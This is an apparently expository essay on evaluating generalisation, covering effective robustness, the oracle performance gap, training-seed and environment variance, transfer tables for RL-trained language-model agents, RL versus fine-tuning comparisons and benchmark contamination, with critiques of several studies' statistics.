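Models that do better on familiar material usually do better on shifted material too, so a high out-of-distribution score may not mean that a model is unusually robust. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) introduced effective robustness to separate the two. The experimenter gives a set of ordinary models both tests and fits a curve to the results. According to *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023), the relationship is roughly a straight line on many image datasets once the accuracies are converted to log-odds:

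$$\log\frac{\beta(x)}{1-\beta(x)} = a + b\,\log\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

For example, let $a = -0.5$ and $b = 1$. A model with 80% in-distribution accuracy should then get 70.8% on the shifted test. If it gets 76%, its effective robustness is 5.2 points. A model with 60% in-distribution accuracy should get 47.6%, so if it gets 55%, its effective robustness is 7.4 points.

The second model has the higher effective robustness but is 21 points less accurate on the shifted test, the kind of case that *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) warns about. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* therefore adds a second measure, relative robustness, which is how much a change to a model raises its accuracy on the shifted test. A useful change should improve both measures.

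*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) applies effective robustness to language models, using the question-answering benchmark SQuAD as the in-distribution test. Using a single in-distribution test works when all the models trained on similar data. Otherwise, no single test is in distribution for all of them, so it is unclear which score to use to predict out-of-distribution performance.

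### Training on the test set

In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues propose a measure that is meant to assess the benchmark itself. They train one copy of a model on a benchmark's training questions and another on its test questions, then give both copies the test. If $P_{\text{train}}$ and $P_{\text{test}}$ are the two copies' accuracies, the oracle performance gap is

$$\text{OPG} = \frac{P_{\text{test}} - P_{\text{train}}}{P_{\text{test}}}.$$

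Chen and colleagues started with the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct, an older open model. The four benchmarks were GSM8K, MATH (competition problems), DeepScaler (a private collection of mathematics problems) and HeadQA (questions from Spanish medical exams). They trained the models with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model tries each question several times and training favours the attempts that beat the group's average. They also trained copies by supervised fine-tuning. The first three columns of numbers give percentage accuracy on the test questions.

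| Benchmark and model | Before training | Reinforcement learning on training questions | Reinforcement learning on test questions | OPG, reinforcement learning | OPG, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 3B | 62.20 | 64.62 | 64.62 | 0.00% | 22.45% |
| MATH, 7B | 68.80 | 74.04 | 74.00 | −0.05% | 34.58% |
| GSM8K, 3B | 83.02 | 87.04 | 87.98 | 1.07% | 4.75% |
| GSM8K, 7B | 88.40 | 91.72 | 91.87 | 0.16% | 4.66% |
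| DeepScaler, 3B | 33.38 | 35.22 | 34.95 | −0.77% | 16.50% |
| DeepScaler, 7B | 35.70 | 42.36 | 42.64 | 0.66% | 36.04% |
| HeadQA, 3B | 54.96 | 67.24 | 67.57 | 0.49% | 25.00% |
| HeadQA, 7B | 52.24 | 75.20 | 75.60 | 0.53% | 32.01% |

For GSM8K and the 3B model, the gap after reinforcement learning is $(87.98 - 87.04)/87.98 = 1.07\%$. Chen and colleagues also tried another reinforcement-learning algorithm, a Llama model, three more benchmarks and various settings, and the gap never exceeded 1.6%. They conclude that the test questions are largely redundant given the training questions, so doing well on unseen questions from these benchmarks is no longer enough to show generalisation.

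### What a small oracle gap could mean

The gap could also be small because the model memorises little during this kind of training. On MATH, reinforcement learning on the test questions themselves raised the 3B model's score only from 62.20% to 64.62%. A model that had memorised the answers would have scored close to 100%. If training on a question barely improves the model's performance on that same question, the gap will be small on almost any benchmark, however different its training and test questions are.

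This is plausible because GRPO gives the model only a reward for each of its own attempts, not the correct answer. If all five attempts at a question are wrong, none of them beats the average, so the reward provides no training signal for that question.

Training on HeadQA's test questions raised the 7B model by 23 points, which seems to fit this explanation less well. But the model may mainly have learned how to handle this type of question, which training questions could teach just as well as test questions. It started below the 3B model, and training on a tenth of the training questions brought it to 72.94%. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, provide further evidence that task familiarity matters. They trained models on one labelled example, then on benchmark questions without answers, rewarding whichever answer the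 model gave most often. On MATH500, a subset of MATH, models trained on half of the questions did almost equally well on the other half. When a base model and its fine-tuned variants were all trained this way, the variants' average lead of about 27 points nearly vanished.

The formula also makes differences look small because it divides by the whole score, most of which the model had before training. On GSM8K, the 3B model gained 4.02 points from training on the training questions and 4.96 from training on the test questions. The first gain is 81% of the second, which suggests less redundancy than the formula's gap of 1.07% does.

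The amount of training data also matters. GSM8K has 7,473 training questions and 1,319 test questions, so the fairest comparison in the paper is with a model trained on 20% of the training questions (about 1,495), which is close to the size of the test set. With that subset, the 3B model scored 83.93%, for a gap of $(87.98 - 83.93)/87.98 = 4.6\%$, almost the same as the 4.75% after fine-tuning. On MATH, the smaller training subsets made no clear difference.

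The contrast with fine-tuning has other problems. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on two versions of the training questions, one with plain answers and one with worked solutions from a stronger model, and the gaps in the table use the second version. With plain answers, the 3B model scored only 16.83% on GSM8K, which would make the gap 75%. The paper does not make clear which format the test questions had, so a difference in format may explain some of the gap. On HeadQA, the scores after fine-tuning on the test questions are 54.96% and 52.24%, the same as before training. This could be a mistake in the table, and both HeadQA fine-tuning gaps depend on these figures.

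Fine-tuning on the test questions made the models worse in five of the eight cases. On MATH, the 3B model fell 22 points to 40.00%, although Chen and colleagues call models trained this way a practical upper bound. Fine-tuning on the training questions with worked solutions lowered the score in all eight cases. The large fine-tuning gaps are therefore weak evidence about the benchmarks, because they are mostly differences between two models that fine-tuning made worse.

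A more informative experiment would add some questions with arbitrary answers to the test set, such as invented serial numbers for invented products. If a model trains on these questions and still gets them wrong, the training method can't make use of having seen the test, so a small gap is little evidence of redundancy. If the model learns them and the gap on the ordinary questions stays near zero, Chen and colleagues' explanation becomes much more likely.

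### Difficulty, distance and altered rules

Chen and colleagues also ran three tests meant to reveal weaknesses not visible in the overall scores. In the first, they had a language model sort MATH problems into five difficulty levels, then trained one copy of each model on each level. The five 7B copies averaged between 78.6% and 80.1% across all levels. But on the hardest level, the copy trained on that level scored 64.0%, while the others averaged 54.9%.

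This shows how an average can hide a difference, but the comparison uses the same problems that the first copy trained on. In a separate test on new problems, the copy trained on the hardest level got 52.5% of the hardest problems right, against an average of 50.6% for the other four copies. Much of the original 9-point lead may therefore come from memorising particular problems. If so, reinforcement learning can memorise more than the MATH result suggests. But the new test seems to have had only about 40 problems per level, and a score near 50% on 40 problems has a standard error of about 8 points.

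They also conclude that training on hard problems helps with easy ones but not the reverse. The 7B results they cite don't show this, because neither copy of the model improved on the level the other was trained on. The copy trained on the hardest level scored 94.5% on the easiest, compared with 95.5% before training, and the copy trained on the easiest level scored 52.0% on the hardest, the same as before training. The 3B results on new problems are somewhat better evidence. Training on either of the two hardest levels gave an average of 78.5%, and training on either of the two easiest gave 72.0%. These figures are probably a little high, because Chen and colleagues chose which stage of training to report by its score on the same test.

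For the second test, they trained on 2,000 closely related problems and sorted the rest into five groups by embedding distance. The table gives the change in accuracy from the starting model, in percentage points.

| Model | Closest | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| 7B | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

The steady decline in both models suggests that the benefit of training fades with distance. The evidence is weaker for Chen and colleagues' claim that narrow training harms performance on distant problems. Each group has only 80 problems, so the losses in the last column amount to three problems for the 3B model and two for the 7B model, which could easily be chance.

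The third test changed a rule in each problem. In one problem, the rule for finding the number of divisors of 12 was to add 3 and 2 instead of multiplying them. The correct answer was then 5, but the model answered 6. The 3B model's accuracy fell from 64.2% on ordinary problems to 36.0% on altered ones, and the 7B model's fell from 74.8% to 41.2%. Three doctoral students checked 50 altered problems and judged about 95% solvable, so faulty problems probably explain only a small part of the drop.

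Chen and colleagues describe the result as definitive evidence that the models recite knowledge instead of reasoning. The published examples show models falling back on the usual rule, but not how often this happens. A better measure would be the share of wrong answers that match the usual rule. The paper also doesn't report how the models scored on the altered problems before reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether the training made them better or worse at following new rules.

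### How much the training seed matters

Chen and colleagues ran each trained model on the test ten times and reported how much its score varied from one set of answers to the next. This variation does not show how the score would change if they trained the model again with a different seed, the number that determines random choices such as the order of the training data.

That variation can be much larger. *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a problem in which the software that generates a model's answers and the software that updates the model assign slightly different probabilities to the same words. In one experiment, a language model was trained on GSM8K and tested on ARC-Challenge (ARC-C), a set of science questions. Over three training seeds, the average score was 72.90% with a standard deviation of 0.65 points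 when this mismatch was left uncorrected, and 67.49% with a standard deviation of 5.67 points when it was corrected exactly.

All the runs used the same 1,172 questions. For a single run scoring about 67%, the usual formula for a sample of questions gives a margin of error of 2.7 points. With all three runs, a standard 95% interval for the average over seeds extends from about 53% to 82%, so it isn't even clear that the exact correction lowered the average score.

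How many seeds are enough depends on the size of the difference. When two methods use the same seeds and test levels, Reveron-Fonseca gives the approximate number needed as

$$n = \frac{7.85\,V}{\delta^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the true difference and $V$ is the variance of the measured difference from seed to seed. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the measured difference has a standard deviation of 11 points, detecting a true difference of 10 points takes 10 seeds and detecting one of 5 points takes 38.

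In Reveron-Fonseca's experiments, about ten seeds were enough to detect a 10-point difference in final success rate. A yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent had learned the task would have needed about a hundred seeds, because 76% of the verdict's variance was evaluation noise. For a fine-tuned language model, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) estimates that it would take about 11 seeds per method to detect a 6.3-point effect and 40 to detect a 3.2-point effect.

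Many experimenters cannot do that many runs, but a few extra seeds still help a lot. *CRAX* (2026), a reinforcement-learning benchmark, reports that the average width of its confidence intervals fell from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. For language-model agents, repeating the test is worthwhile even without retraining. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran six agents ten times each on a set of coding tasks and found that an agent's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run.

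### Environments as the sample

More episodes give a more precise score on the environments in the test, but they may reveal little about new environments. Suppose a model succeeds in 90%, 70%, 40% and 20% of episodes in four unfamiliar environments, with 1,000 episodes in each. The average is 55%. For a fixed set of $T$ tasks with success rates $p_1, \dots, p_T$ and $n$ episodes each, *Evo-DexBench* (2026), a robotics benchmark, uses the standard error

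$$\text{SE}_{\text{fixed}} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + \dots + p_T(1-p_T)}{n\,T^2}},$$

which is 0.7 points here. This is the right figure for a claim about those four environments.

For a claim about other environments of the same kind, the sample size is four. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the four success rates, the standard error is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{new}} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{T}} = \frac{31.1}{\sqrt{4}} = 15.5 \text{ points}.$$

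With only four environments, the 95% interval extends about 49 points either way, so the score is almost uninformative. Even this calculation assumes that the four are a random sample of the kind of environment in question, but researchers usually choose environments that are available and easy to run.

The same distinction applies to ordinary benchmarks. *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first but not the second. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) applies the distinction to its own results, noting that its 1,080 episodes "are not 1,080 independent problems" because they reuse 24 basic tasks.

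Reveron-Fonseca's method shows how to divide a limited number of episodes. For $n_s$ training seeds, $n_m$ maps and $n_r$ attempts at each map, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{n_s} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{map}}}{n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}\times\text{map}}}{n_s n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{n_s n_m n_r}.$$

The second term applies only to claims about new maps. The third is included because which maps are hard may vary between seeds. Suppose the four variances, in the order of the formula, are 0.0025, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.12. If each of 3 seeds makes 10 attempts at each of 10 maps, the standard error is 7.7 percentage points. With 100 maps and one attempt per seed at each, it is 4.1 points for the same 300 episodes. Keeping 10 maps and making 1,000 attempts per seed at each would reduce it only to 7.4 points.

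Agarwal and colleagues recommend computing confidence intervals with a stratified bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the training runs within each task and recalculates the overall score. The tasks stay the same, so the intervals reflect how the score might change with new runs on those tasks, but not the uncertainty about new tasks.

### A reporting checklist

- **Scores:** Give the scores on the training levels, on new levels from the same source and on the shifted test, before any gap or ratio.
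- **References:** Give the scores of the starting model and a simple baseline, such as a random policy, on the same shifted test.
- **Tasks:** List the result for each task or environment, and state the floor, the ceiling and any threshold.
- **Sample sizes:** State the numbers of training seeds, environments, levels and episodes separately, and show the result for each seed.
- **Scope:** State whether the interval applies to the tested environments or to new ones.
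- **Model selection:** State which stage of training the score comes from and how it was chosen. Agarwal and colleagues found that one algorithm, CURL, had appeared better than another, DER, partly because its developers reported the best score reached during training instead of the final one. With the same scoring rule for both, DER came out ahead.

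## Measuring transfer after reinforcement learning on language models

To measure transfer, an experimenter trains a language model in one environment, tests it in several, and subtracts the starting model's score from the trained model's score in each. Repeating this with different training environments gives a transfer table, with a row for each training environment and a column for each test environment.

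### A transfer table with five environments

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, built such a table from WebShop, ALFWorld and three other text environments. In SearchQA the agent answers questions with the help of a search engine, in TextCraft it crafts Minecraft items, and in BabyAI it moves around a grid world. They trained the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct with GRPO and averaged the scores over eight attempts at each test task. These are the scores of the 3B model:

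| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further (starting model) | 15.30 | 23.66 | 14.50 | 13.19 | 61.83 |
| WebShop | 87.86 | 25.84 | 18.50 | 23.06 | 70.91 |
| SearchQA | 22.97 | 41.78 | 22.75 | 12.13 | 65.72 |
| TextCraft | 14.46 | 22.16 | 73.88 | 11.00 | 63.73 |
| ALFWorld | 21.86 | 23.50 | 24.88 | 91.81 | 64.68 |
| BabyAI | 28.36 | 22.63 | 16.75 | 4.50 | 86.55 |

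Let $S_{ij}$ be the score in environment $j$ after training in environment $i$, $S_{0j}$ the starting model's score there, and $n$ the number of environments. Then

$$\text{held-in gain}_i = S_{ii} - S_{0i}, \qquad \text{held-out gain}_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} (S_{ij} - S_{0j}).$$

For the model trained on ALFWorld, the held-in gain is $91.81 - 13.19 = 78.62$ points. Its score changed by +6.56 in WebShop, −0.16 in SearchQA, +10.38 in TextCraft and +2.85 in BabyAI. The held-out gain is the average of these four changes, 4.91, and the overall gain is the average of all five, 19.65.

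| Trained on | 3B held-in | 3B held-out | 3B overall | 7B held-in | 7B held-out | 7B overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 72.56 | 6.28 | 19.54 | 57.91 | 4.75 | 15.38 |
| SearchQA | 18.12 | 4.69 | 7.37 | 14.93 | 5.91 | 7.71 |
| TextCraft | 59.38 | −0.66 | 11.35 | 47.25 | 6.65 | 14.77 |
| ALFWorld | 78.62 | 4.91 | 19.65 | 65.44 | 3.13 | 15.59 |
| BabyAI | 24.72 | 1.40 | 6.06 | 21.79 | −3.23 | 1.77 |
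| Average | 50.68 | 3.32 | 12.79 | 41.46 | 3.44 | 11.05 |

These figures come from the individual scores. The paper prints an overall gain of 4.56 for the 3B model trained on SearchQA, which must be a mistake, but its other overall gains are right.

Training adds 40 to 50 points in the training environment and about 3 points in held-out environments. The overall gain is a poor measure of transfer because it mixes the two. Among the 7B models, the one trained on ALFWorld has the highest overall gain but only the fourth-highest held-out gain, because 84% of its total gain is in ALFWorld.

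The average held-out gain also depends on which environments are tested. The four 7B models trained on other environments improved on BabyAI by an average of 10.6 points. Without BabyAI, the average held-out gain of the 7B models would fall from 3.44 to 1.65 points. On SearchQA and ALFWorld, models trained on other environments gained nothing on average.

Another problem is that each row's average leaves out a different environment, the one used for training. The 7B model trained on SearchQA has a higher average gain than the one trained on WebShop (5.91 points against 4.75) because its average includes an 18-point gain on WebShop, which the WebShop model's average excludes. On the three environments that neither model trained on, the WebShop model gained 5.6 points and the SearchQA model 1.7.

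### Harder tasks and a second environment

Xi and colleagues also measured a much smaller shift, from easy to hard tasks within the same environment. They classified tasks by how often the untrained 7B model succeeded. Training this model only on easy tasks raised its score on hard ones by an average of 39.7 points, nearly nine-tenths of the 45.0-point gain from training on hard tasks. Many "hard" tasks may have been hard only because the untrained model could not yet operate the environment. In WebShop, for example, training on easy tasks raised the score on hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%.

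The paper recommends training on easy tasks first and hard ones afterwards. Averaged over the five environments, this beats training on a random mixture by 1.0 point for the 3B model and 0.2 points for the 7B model. These gains are too small to show much without repeated training runs.

In another experiment, they trained the 7B model in one environment and then in a second, for all 20 ordered pairs. The second round of training lowered the score in the first environment by an average of only 2.0 points, although the TextCraft score fell by 9 points after training on SearchQA. The earlier training did not help the model reach a higher final score in the second environment. Compared with training in that environment alone, the score was lower in 15 of the 20 pairs, and 2.3 points lower on average over all 20. These results don't support the paper's claim that such models match or exceed single-environment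 training.

### What the interface explains

Xi and colleagues attribute the uneven transfer to differences in background knowledge and interface. Their best example is training on SearchQA, which raised the 3B model's WebShop score by 7.7 points and the 7B model's by 18.5. Both environments require search queries. In one published case, the starting model pasted the whole instruction into the store's search bar, while the model trained on SearchQA searched for the key details.

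After training on BabyAI, the 7B model's WebShop score fell from 28.59 to 10.25, and the paper's explanation for this drop is less convincing. The explanation is that the model may have come to depend on the list of available actions, which BabyAI provides at every step and WebShop does not. But TextCraft and ALFWorld have no such list either, and the same model improved slightly on both. The 3B model trained on BabyAI even gained 13 points on WebShop.

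The loss is probably not a chance result of one training run. Adding BabyAI training also lowered the WebShop scores of 7B models first trained on TextCraft (by 15.3 points), ALFWorld (8.6) and SearchQA (2.7).

Performance on ALFWorld was difficult to improve by training in other environments. Xi and colleagues attribute this to strict rules for valid actions and sparse feedback, since ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens." after every invalid action. However, their list of five environment properties has identical entries for ALFWorld and TextCraft, and models trained in other environments improved on TextCraft by 4 to 6 points on average. The number of action types might matter more, since TextCraft has three and ALFWorld has thirteen. A direct test would keep the tasks the same and change only the interface, for instance by hiding BabyAI's action list.

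### When training lowers held-out scores

Liu and colleagues also used WebShop and ALFWorld, along with Sokoban and SciWorld. Training raised held-in scores by 20 to 61 points, but held-out scores fell in 16 of 18 cases. The average change in held-out scores across all 18 cases was a drop of 6.1 points.

The two studies' results differ even on the same pair of environments. Xi and colleagues trained two Qwen models on ALFWorld, and both then scored about 6 points higher on WebShop. Liu and colleagues also trained on ALFWorld, from two Llama starting models, and WebShop scores fell by 19.2 and 7.8 points.

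The choice of starting model probably explains part of this. The first Llama starting model scored 34.4% on WebShop because it had already been trained there briefly, and training on ALFWorld reduced its score to 15.2%. This is a loss of 19 points from the starting model, but a gain of about 15 over the original Llama model, which almost never succeeded. That gain would not show that training on ALFWorld's household tasks improves performance on WebShop, because it is left over from the earlier WebShop training.

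Liu and colleagues looked for properties of the training environment that are associated with smaller losses. One was the richness of its observations, measured by their average length in characters. Another was planning complexity, measured by the average number of steps per attempt, with failures counted as 50 steps. The table gives the results from their second starting model.

| Trained on | Characters per observation | Steps per attempt | Held-in gain | Held-out gain |
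|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 60.6 | −6.7 |

Training on the two environments with both long observations and long attempts lowered held-out scores the least. Realism seems to matter less, since Sokoban is an abstract puzzle. But four environments are very few for testing two properties, and the amount learned could also explain the pattern. SciWorld has the smallest held-in gain, and ALFWorld the largest. When the experimenters trained longer on SciWorld, until its held-in gain reached 41.8 points, the average drop in held-out score grew from 2.2 to 4.0. This is still smaller than ALFWorld's drop, so the amount learned probably explains only part of the pattern.

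They then tested the first property more directly by adding irrelevant text, such as a remark that the wall is blue, to the observations in half of the training attempts. Held-out scores rose in 11 of 15 cases, and the average gain over all 15 was 2.8 points. This is better evidence than the table because the task stayed the same. But the paper's summary percentages for the first starting model overstate the effect. For training on ALFWorld, the paper reports an improvement of 32.6%, while the improvement calculated from its success rates is 19.9%. One suggested addition is a WebShop page on a monitor in an ALFWorld room. If WebShop is also a test environment, this puts test-like text into training.

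Written reasoning also made a large difference to transfer. A model trained on ALFWorld without step-by-step thinking scored 0.8% on WebShop, compared with 15.2% for one trained with it. On ALFWorld itself, the model without thinking did slightly better (77.0% against 73.0%), so an in-distribution test would have missed the problem. But the paper does not give the starting model's scores without thinking, so some of the gap on WebShop may come from the lack of reasoning during the test rather than from training.

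### Transfer between subjects

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, asked the same question about ordinary problems in mathematics, programming and knowledge-intensive subjects such as law and medicine. They compared 18 openly available models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the domains a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others.

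Results varied widely around these averages. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in their own domains. Three models lost more than 20 points each in other domains, while the other 15 gained an average of 1.3 points there. The models also differ in their training data and methods, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the domain.

For a cleaner test, Hu and colleagues trained separate copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from a single domain. Training on mathematics also helped with programming but lowered scores on knowledge questions. Training on knowledge questions helped with mathematics but lowered scores on knowledge questions. The problems within that domain may have too little in common for practice on some to help with others.

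They repeated the mathematics experiment with a different starting model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct:

| Starting model | Gain in mathematics | Gain in other domains | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 3.13 | −1.81 | 4.94 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 6.47 | 1.41 | 5.06 |

Hu and colleagues focus on the last column and conclude that generalisation is similarly weak in both models. But one model got worse outside mathematics while the other improved, and that difference matters more to anyone who wants to use them. The gap between in-domain and out-of-domain gains also grew during training before levelling off, so testing an early checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) would have given a more favourable result.

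### New variants and new task families

"Unseen tasks" can mean new versions of familiar tasks or entirely new kinds of task. In *Rollout-Time Intervention*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) report results for each separately on Claw-Eval, a varied set of agent tasks. They chose 20 tasks that their starting model rarely solved. For each, they generated eight training variants with the same structure and tools but different names, dates, numbers and documents. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on these 160 variants, either with ordinary GRPO or with their own method, which uses the grading criteria to correct failed attempts during training. The table gives success rates in per cent.

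| Test tasks | Before training | GRPO | With corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 originals from the trained families | 26.25 | 52.50 | 85.00 |
| 179 tasks from untrained families | 54.34 | 56.56 | 62.92 |

None of the 199 test tasks was in the training set, so one could report only the first row and accurately claim a 59-point gain on unseen tasks. But the gain on untrained families was 8.6 points, or 2.2 with ordinary GRPO.

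Familiarity explains only part of the difference between the rows. The 20 original tasks had more room for improvement, and Chen and colleagues chose them partly because the failures seemed to reflect a lack of skill. Some of the other 179 are effectively impossible in the test environment because evidence is unavailable or the grader rejects correct answers. As a share of the points missing before training, the gains were 80% and 19%, so a large difference remains.

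### A vendor's evidence

Surge AI builds training environments, so it has an interest in showing that they teach general skills. In announcing one such result, the company makes a good case for outside benchmarks, since held-out tasks from the training environment use the same tools, graders and templates as the training tasks.

In the paper behind the announcement, *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 office-style tasks, none of which involved software engineering. They first trained it to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, and then trained it with reinforcement learning.

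| Test | Type of task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 held-out tasks | Same as training | 10.0 | 27.5 |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks with many tools | 22.2 | 31.8 |
| τ²-Bench | Customer service | 54.8 | 60.1 |
| BFCL-V4 | Calls to software functions | 55.7 | 59.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to existing software | 20.5 | 26.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Command-line work | 44.9 | 47.7 |

The results on the two software benchmarks are the most interesting because those benchmarks are furthest from the training tasks. Toolathlon shows the largest gain of the outside benchmarks, but it is a less demanding test of transfer because the training tasks were modelled on it and reused some of its tools. The company also considered Toolathlon scores when choosing the starting model.

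The reward also makes the result harder to interpret. An attempt that met less than half of the grading criteria could still earn up to 0.40 out of 1 by calling tools, using more than three different ones and finishing normally. The company's announcement lists finishing tasks among several improvements that the reward did not explicitly encourage, but the reward described in the paper did encourage finishing normally. In Toolathlon's office category, where the starting model had scored zero, some of the 16.5-point gain may come from the model simply trying harder and producing an answer. Mehta and colleagues did not train a version without this effort reward, which would have helped show how much of the gain came from effort.

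The trained model also checked its work more. On SWE-Bench Pro, it ran a formal test in 73.3% of attempts, up from 37.5%, although it was not explicitly rewarded for testing. This looks like a useful habit that transferred, but the model may have learned it from Kimi's examples. The experiment had only one training run and was not designed to separate the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning, so the result is evidence only for the training recipe as a whole.

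*EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study from the company, found a similar pattern. A model trained in a simulated customer-support organisation gained 11.4 points on new tasks there and 4.5 to 7.4 points on three outside tests.

### Reinforcement learning against fine-tuning

The title of Chu and colleagues' 2025 paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, became a slogan for one side of a continuing dispute over whether reinforcement learning generalises better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). One of their tests is a card game in which jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Models trained with reinforcement learning handled the change better than those trained with SFT.

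In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) later trained both kinds of model from the same starting models on the same dataset. The table shows their results averaged over three mathematics tests and five sets of general questions.

| Model | Mathematics | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, starting model | 13.1 | 38.0 |
| After fine-tuning | 31.7 | 32.6 |
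| After reinforcement learning | 41.2 | 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, starting model | 17.8 | 53.7 |
| After fine-tuning | 30.8 | 40.8 |
| After reinforcement learning | 34.9 | 55.6 |

Reinforcement learning does better than fine-tuning in every column, but in the larger model most of its lead on general questions arises because fine-tuning lowered scores, while reinforcement learning raised them by only 1.9 points. CommonsenseQA alone accounts for 62% of that lead, because fine-tuning lowered the model's score on it from 77.6% to 30.1%. These results are better evidence that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than fine-tuning does than evidence that it teaches skills useful everywhere. Reinforcement learning can still cause forgetting, as the losses measured by Hu and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues show.

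The comparison can change with how the experimenter runs each method, including the choice of prompts. If every prompt in the card game gives the same values for the face cards, a model can get a perfect training score without using the stated values. Fine-tuning on such prompts may teach the model to ignore the rule, and varying the wording or the values could remove much of fine-tuning's disadvantage. But if the test values appear in training, the test no longer measures how the model handles a new rule.

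The variety of the fine-tuning data also matters. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, fine-tuning limited the performance lost to later training only in environments included in the fine-tuning mixture. The mixture included WebShop, where later training on Sokoban cut the fine-tuned model's performance by 11% and the other model's by 56%. Sokoban was not in the mixture, and later training on WebShop cut the fine-tuned model's Sokoban score by 36% while slightly raising the other model's.

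The choice of checkpoint can also favour one training method. In the robot experiments described earlier, the imitation policy did better in shifted environments after much less training. Reinforcement learning can also go on too long. When Mehta and colleagues continued for a second and third pass over the same tasks, performance did not improve and eventually fell. A fair comparison would use the same rule to choose both checkpoints, or compare models with equal held-in scores. Shi and colleagues' 7B models had nearly equal scores on one mathematics test, MATH500, with 69.2% after fine-tuning and 71.4% after reinforcement learning, so their 15-point difference on general questions is hard to attribute to unequal progress in mathematics.

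### Controls for format, length and recovered ability

A model can improve on a held-out test without having transferred a skill, for example because it has learned to give answers that the grader can read. Hu and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scores 3.26% on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions with the possible answers yes, no and maybe. Guessing would score far higher, so the low score probably reflects the format of the model's answers more than its medical knowledge. Training that fixed the format could raise the score by 30 points without teaching the model anything medical.

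A format-only control can measure how much of a held-out gain comes from learning to produce readable answers or valid actions. The experimenter trains a second copy of the starting model on the same prompts for the same number of steps, but rewards any readable answer or valid action, correct or not. Suppose the starting model scores 20% in a held-out environment, the format-only copy 32% and the fully trained model 35%. The fully trained model gains 15 points over the starting model, but only 3 of them depend on having rewarded correct answers.

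Longer answers are another possible cause, since a model that writes more has more room to work through a problem and correct mistakes. Both models should have the same token limit, and a plot of their scores at several limits would show whether the trained model is still ahead when both write the same amount. For agents, the number of turns also matters. In Xi and colleagues' BabyAI experiments, training on easy tasks reduced the 3B model's average from 10.8 turns to 4.2, and the tests allowed 20. An agent that has only learned not to waste turns could finish more tasks in any environment with such a limit. Giving the starting model 40 turns would show how much of the difference disappears.

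Reinforcement learning may also restore an ability that an earlier training stage damaged. In the study by Shi and colleagues, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B scores 30.1% on CommonsenseQA, down from 77.6% before fine-tuning. If reinforcement learning on mathematics then raised the score to 70%, this would look like 40 points of transfer from mathematics to common sense, but the model would still be below its original level. Testing every earlier version of the model would reveal the earlier loss, and repeating the experiment from several starting models would show whether the gain depends on one model's history.

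Even with an undamaged starting model, training may mainly make existing abilities more reliable. Shi and colleagues found a small set of internal features that reinforcement learning had strengthened, and amplifying them in the starting model improved its performance without further training. The Claw-Eval results also suggest this. Chen and colleagues gave each model up to four attempts per task and averaged the results over the different numbers of attempts. On the untrained families, the share of tasks solved at least once rose from 65.1% to 70.7%, while the share solved on every attempt rose more, from 43.6% to 54.5%.

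## Why public benchmarks for generalisation are hard to build and keep

Most of the outside tests in these transfer studies are public benchmarks. Because the tasks are public, other teams can run them, check the grading and compare their own models. But anyone can also train on the tests, or on similar tasks. That training can bring a test into distribution even though its questions haven't changed, as with the 30-step paths in the shortest-path study.

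### Three ways a test stops being out of distribution

The simplest problem is that test questions or answers can leak into the training data. Keeping them secret protects against this, and the search and recitation methods described earlier can sometimes detect it.

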